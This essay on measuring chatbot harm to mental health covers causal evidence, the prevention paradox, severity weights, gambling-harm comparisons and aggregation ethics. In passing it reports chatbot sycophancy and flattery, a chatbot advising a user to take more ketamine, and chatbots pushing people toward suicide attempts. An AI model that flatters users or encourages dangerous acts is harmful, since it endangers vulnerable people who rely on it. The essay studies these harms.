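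The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed cluster more tightly in time. In most of the 86 with a known date, the harm reportedly began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The timing is consistent with these changes causing harm, but the support group began collecting the reports in August 2025, and people who fill in such a form are likely to describe something recent.

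OpenAI measured how its October 2025 update changed ChatGPT's replies but not what happened to the people who read them, so it missed a chance to learn whether the update reduced harm. It could give the next set of safeguards to a random half of users a month early, then ask volunteers in both halves about their health and any hospital visits. Better outcomes in the half with the safeguards would show that better replies prevent harm.

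### Harm that chatbots prevent

The effect of chatbots on the number of suicides, breakdowns or lonely people is a net figure:

net harm = harm caused − harm prevented

Suppose a chatbot persuades 1,000 suicidal people not to make an attempt and pushes 200 others into one, so that there are 800 fewer attempts than there would have been without it. Lawsuits, newspapers and incident databases could record only the 200, because someone who was talked out of an attempt has nothing to report. The figures could just as easily be reversed, and the public record would look much the same.

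Chatbots could help people in crisis, many of whom have no professional help. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that only 50.3% of American adults with such thoughts received any mental health treatment that year. Some of the others may have no one to talk to except a chatbot.

Direct evidence of benefit is mostly short-term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people's loneliness scores were about a fifth lower after a session with a companion chatbot than before it. Over the week-long study, though, loneliness also declined in a control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring. The student trial, which lasted twice as long, found an improvement in mood but not in loneliness. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes an earlier study in which users of companion apps valued the emotional support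 and the chance to rehearse social situations, but signs of distress in their writing also increased.

A net benefit wouldn't excuse the 200 attempts in the example. If better replies could prevent them without losing any of the 1,000, the developer should make that change.

### What a transcript can prove

A single conversation can be strong evidence that a chatbot caused harm when the chatbot introduces an idea, the user objects, the chatbot overcomes the objection, and the user reports acting on the idea. The evidence is stronger still if the action depends on a detail the chatbot supplied, such as a dose. Eugene Torres took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice, and it is hard to argue that he would have done so anyway.

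That argument is stronger for an action than for an illness. The advice can explain why Torres took more of the drug, but it doesn't show whether he would have developed delusions without the chatbot. A transcript also can't rule out that he would have found the same encouragement on an internet forum, and it omits what he heard from friends or read elsewhere that week.

Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is limited evidence that the chatbot caused the harm. Doctors who suspect a drug reaction stop the drug to see whether the symptoms fade. But when a hospital admits a manic patient, it may limit phone access on the same day that it starts medication and restores regular sleep. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

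Developers could get closer to knowing whether a chatbot causes harm because its replies are partly random. When two people send nearly the same message, one reply may discourage a dangerous plan while the other goes along with it. Comparing what those people wrote over the following weeks would come close to an experiment, without anyone having to give a bad reply on purpose. This would work best for short exchanges, since no two conversations are still alike after 500 messages, and it would miss anyone who never wrote again.

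## How to compare rare grave harms with common small ones

Even with a complete record of chatbot harms, people could disagree about where harm concentrates, because they could add up the cases differently. Public health researchers have argued about this problem for decades, over heart disease, alcohol and gambling.

### The prevention paradox

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. In his figures, women aged 40 and over were at least 18 times as likely as women under 30 to have a baby with the condition, but they had only 1% of all births and accounted for 13% of cases. Women under 30 accounted for about half of cases.

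The same can happen with chatbots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 of a million users are vulnerable and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm in a year, which gives 10 cases. The other 990,000 each have a 1 in 20,000 chance, which gives about 50. About five in six cases then occur among users who aren't vulnerable, even though each vulnerable user faces 20 times the risk.

If a share *s* of users is vulnerable, they produce most of the cases only when

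their risk / everyone else's risk > (1 − s) / s

If 1% of users are vulnerable, their risk has to be 99 times that of other users before they account for half the cases. If 5% are vulnerable, 19 times is enough, so a twentyfold risk would put most cases among them. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, makes the general point that targeting people at high risk can be more efficient when many of the cases arise among them. Part of the dispute about chatbots therefore depends on how many people count as vulnerable.

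Rose used the name "prevention paradox" for a consequence of this arithmetic, that a measure can do a lot for a population but very little for each person in it. Halving the risk for the 990,000 would prevent about 25 cases, but each user would have only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being helped. Later works, such as *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, also use the name for the arithmetic itself.

Rose's second argument, as Marmot explains in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, was that if everyone in a country smoked the same amount, a study within that country couldn't identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. It would find only what made some smokers more susceptible than others. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters all its users, a comparison of harmed and unharmed users might find that the harmed ones were lonelier or had a history of illness. Researchers could then blame vulnerability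 and miss the flattery. To detect the effect of flattery, they would have to compare users of different models or randomly assign people to replies with and without flattery.

### Adding severity

The 60 cases in the example might not be equally bad. Studies of the burden of disease handle this by giving each harm a weight:

total damage = people exposed × harm rate × severity weight

If the vulnerable users' cases are more than five times as grave as the others, they account for most of the harm even though there are far fewer of them. The ranking can also change if one kind of case is reported more often than the other.

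| | Vulnerable users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10 | 50 |
| Damage if vulnerable users' cases are ten times as grave | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded cases if half of the first group and one in 50 of the second are reported | 5 | 1 |
| Recorded damage, with both assumptions | 50 | 1 |

With these weights, the vulnerable group suffers about two-thirds of the damage, but it would account for 98% of the damage in the record. Grave harms are more likely to be reported and also get more weight, so applying severity weights to a list of lawsuits or news stories partly counts severity twice.

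The best-developed set of weights comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares the damage from illnesses and injuries. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, after multiplying each year of poor health by a disability weight. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) describes the scale, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Members of the public read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. When nearly everyone chose the same person, the two people's conditions received very different weights.

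The *gbds 2010 disability weights* give a tension-type headache a weight of 0.04, so one day of it is equivalent to losing about an hour of healthy life. Someone who dies with 60 years left to live loses 525,600 hours, which equals about 550,000 one-day headaches. Given the published uncertainty range for the headache's weight, the number of headaches could be anywhere from about 350,000 to 880,000.

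Suppose that a chatbot causes one such death a year among a million users and gives 200,000 others a bad day, for example by encouraging them to start an argument. The death and the bad days do equal harm if each bad day is equivalent to losing 2.6 hours of healthy life. The death does more harm than all the bad days combined if each is only as bad as one headache, but less if each is as bad as three days of headache.

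Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth, and the existing weights would be an unreliable guide. They measure loss of health rather than welfare, so a lower grade or a lost $600 would not count unless it made someone ill. They are also sensitive to wording. When Salomon and colleagues revised the description of complete hearing loss, partly to mention social isolation, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. A similar increase in the weight of a small chatbot harm would reduce the number of cases needed to equal one death to less than a sixth.

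The comparison between illness and death is especially weak. The researchers placed the weights on a scale that includes death by asking people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that improve health. Those questions didn't seem to produce valid answers in the newer European surveys, so the researchers used answers from an earlier round.

### How the ranking changed for gamblers

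Gambling researchers have had nearly the same dispute, and they have data on it. In *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared the self-reported health of 2,603 Australian gamblers, adjusting for other conditions such as anxiety and heavy drinking. They then combined the differences with a population survey from the state of Victoria, in which there were about nine low-risk and three moderate-risk gamblers for every "problem gambler".

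The first row of the table shows their result. The other rows apply two older sets of weights to the same population. Each cell gives the weight, then the group's share of the total harm.

| Weights | Low risk | Moderate risk | Problem gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browne and colleagues, 2022 | 0.005, 15% | 0.050, 53% | 0.099, 33% |
| Earlier study of self-reported health | 0.030, 42% | 0.057, 29% | 0.181, 29% |
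| Earlier Victorian population study | 0.13, 46% | 0.29, 37% | 0.44, 18% |

Low-risk gamblers move from last place to first. Problem gamblers suffer the most harm per person in every row but never account for more than about a third of the total harm. The 0.005 for low-risk gamblers is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so their true share could be zero. A small error in the weight for the largest group can change the ranking, and for chatbots the largest group is people whom an ordinary reply harms slightly or not at all.

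Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, object that researchers can inflate the harm to low-risk people by defining harm too loosely. If a slightly smaller savings account and homelessness each count as one harm, the larger group will nearly always have the higher total. Volberg, Zorn and Williams found that lower-severity groups accounted for 72.9% of the harms in Massachusetts, but they did not weight the harms by severity. In a similar Finnish study, the most severe group had over half of the harms to health and relationships and of those involving crime.

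Browne, Rawat and colleagues accept much of this in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (2021). They write that people can get any answer they like by choosing which outcomes count and where to set the threshold. They propose measuring how much each person's health or wellbeing has fallen, without dividing people into harmed and unharmed. This is better than counting harmed people, but someone still has to choose the measure, and the table shows how much that choice matters.

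Thresholds matter just as much for chatbots. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored real health conversations from four countries in the Global South and classed about one in five as high-risk, meaning a score of 3 or below. Only 4.4 to 6.0% got the lowest score, so counting those alone would cut the high-risk rate to about a quarter of that. In every country, most users had at least one high-risk conversation. If each conversation had a one in five chance of being high-risk, a person who had four would have a 59% chance of at least one. These ratings don't measure how many people came to harm.

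### Whether small harms can outweigh a death

All of this assumes that it makes sense to add one person's small loss to another's. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues against doing so in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a worker at a television station is trapped under equipment and getting painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. On this view, 200,000 people each having a bad day because of a chatbot doesn't amount to a harm as serious as one teenager's death, since nobody experiences the total.

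Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough small harms can together outweigh a grave one. He notes that most people accept speed limits that lead to some deaths, although a lower limit would only slow everyone's journey a little. If small inconveniences could never outweigh a death, we would have to keep lowering the limit for as long as that saved anyone. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to accept any amount of inconvenience to ordinary users to prevent one more death.

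One reply is that drivers share both the danger and the convenience, so a higher speed limit can benefit each of them overall. This works less well for chatbots if a small group bears most of the danger while everyone else saves time on emails. The reply also depends on knowing each person's risk, and Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* questions what such a figure measures. The same user's risk might be 1 in 20,000 when estimated from the general public and 1 in 1,000 when estimated from people who have recently stopped sleeping.

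Some philosophers take a middle position. Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), argues that smaller harms count against a grave one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Many lost legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Among chatbot harms, strokes after bad medical advice would count against a death, but embarrassment would not. It is hard to decide where to draw the line, because harms just below it are ignored however many people suffer them, while harms just above it can be added up across a million people.

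Even someone who refuses to add up small harms across different people has good reason to add them up within one person's life. A student who skips a little practice every week for six years may end up unable to do a job they wanted. That is a large loss to one person, and calling it "diffuse" understates it.

These positions also affect what evidence researchers should collect. If small harms add up across people, the most useful evidence would come from large trials and surveys of ordinary users. If they don't, researchers should concentrate on finding grave cases, for example through hospitals and coroners. The middle position would make serious but non-fatal harm a priority. Following individuals for years would be useful on any of these views.

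### Irreversible harm, children and people in crisis

Some people think irreversible harm should count extra. A person who loses money can earn more, and a developer can correct a model that gives poor advice, but no one can bring back someone who has died. Others object that this would count permanence twice, because a death already counts as all the years the person would have lived. Salomon and colleagues found that people compared conditions in almost the same way whether the conditions lasted a week or a lifetime. The weight therefore describes how bad a condition is, and its length is counted separately.

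A better argument for treating irreversible harm differently is that a developer can't repair the damage done while it waits for evidence. After waiting a year, it could still repair some of the damage from a reversible harm, but it couldn't undo any suicides. That is a reason to act earlier on weaker evidence, even if irreversible harm gets no extra weight. Some everyday harms might qualify too, such as a child never learning to write well.

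Children and people in crisis may also deserve priority. They are less able to judge a chatbot's advice or to accept its risks knowingly, and people in crisis are already badly off. Browne and colleagues' 2022 calculation instead makes "the democratic assumption that every individual's utility is equally important". A child's death already counts as more lost years than an adult's. Giving it further priority means giving less to a 50-year-old who had a stroke after following a chatbot's advice, and whose family may see no reason for the difference.

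In the invented example with equally grave cases, giving priority to vulnerable people would change the ranking only if each of their cases counted more than five times as much as anyone else's. A smaller weighting could still decide which problem to fix first when two remedies cost about the same. It would also make it more urgent to collect better data on teenagers.

### Protecting a few people or changing the default

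Which remedy is better depends on how heavily severe cases are weighted. A targeted safeguard that detects 60% of the 10,000 vulnerable users and halves the risk for those it detects would prevent three of the 60 cases. Changing the chatbot's default behaviour to reduce everyone's risk by 10% would prevent six. But if the vulnerable users' cases are ten times as grave as the others, the safeguard would prevent 30 units of damage and the default change about 15.

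Targeting also has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of the other users, that is 19,800 people, more than three times the 6,000 it correctly finds. These errors hardly matter if the safeguard is a gentler tone, but they matter a great deal if the chatbot ends the conversation, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) warns that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful. *The High-benefit Approach* points out that in medicine, the people at highest risk aren't always the ones a treatment helps most. Similarly, a warning from a chatbot might do nothing for a man in a manic episode but help someone who has only begun to lose sleep.

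Default changes have the opposite problem because they affect everyone, including people who were never going to be harmed. *Combating Disease Mongering* argues that Rose's followers have forgotten his warnings about this. If a new default harmed one user in 100,000, it would cause ten cases in the example and prevent only six. A chatbot that tells everyone with a headache to see a doctor might cause such harm if some people stopped asking about symptoms.

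Rose thought it safer to remove something harmful than to add something protective, and wanted anyone proposing an addition to prove it was safe. By that standard, a developer would need less evidence to make a chatbot less flattering than to add warnings to every answer. Reducing flattery might still be hard to justify commercially, because users tend to prefer it and almost none would notice the benefit of removing it.

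Developers may also favour targeted protection for reasons unrelated to how well it works. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes how money and political attention drift towards high-risk individuals. A company can point to a suicidal user whom its safeguard helped, but not to someone who avoided falling out with a sister because the chatbot was slightly more balanced.

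The two approaches can work together, and Rose thought they usually should. A developer could also change the default only for certain kinds of question, which would avoid having to work out who is vulnerable. Relationship advice seems to be one candidate, given its rates of disempowerment, and health is another. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, about 40 to 48% of conversations about a particular condition and its care were high-risk, compared with 8 to 12% of those seeking general health information. More careful answers about specific conditions would reach the man who asks whether he still needs his blood-pressure tablets, even though he would not have seemed to be in crisis.
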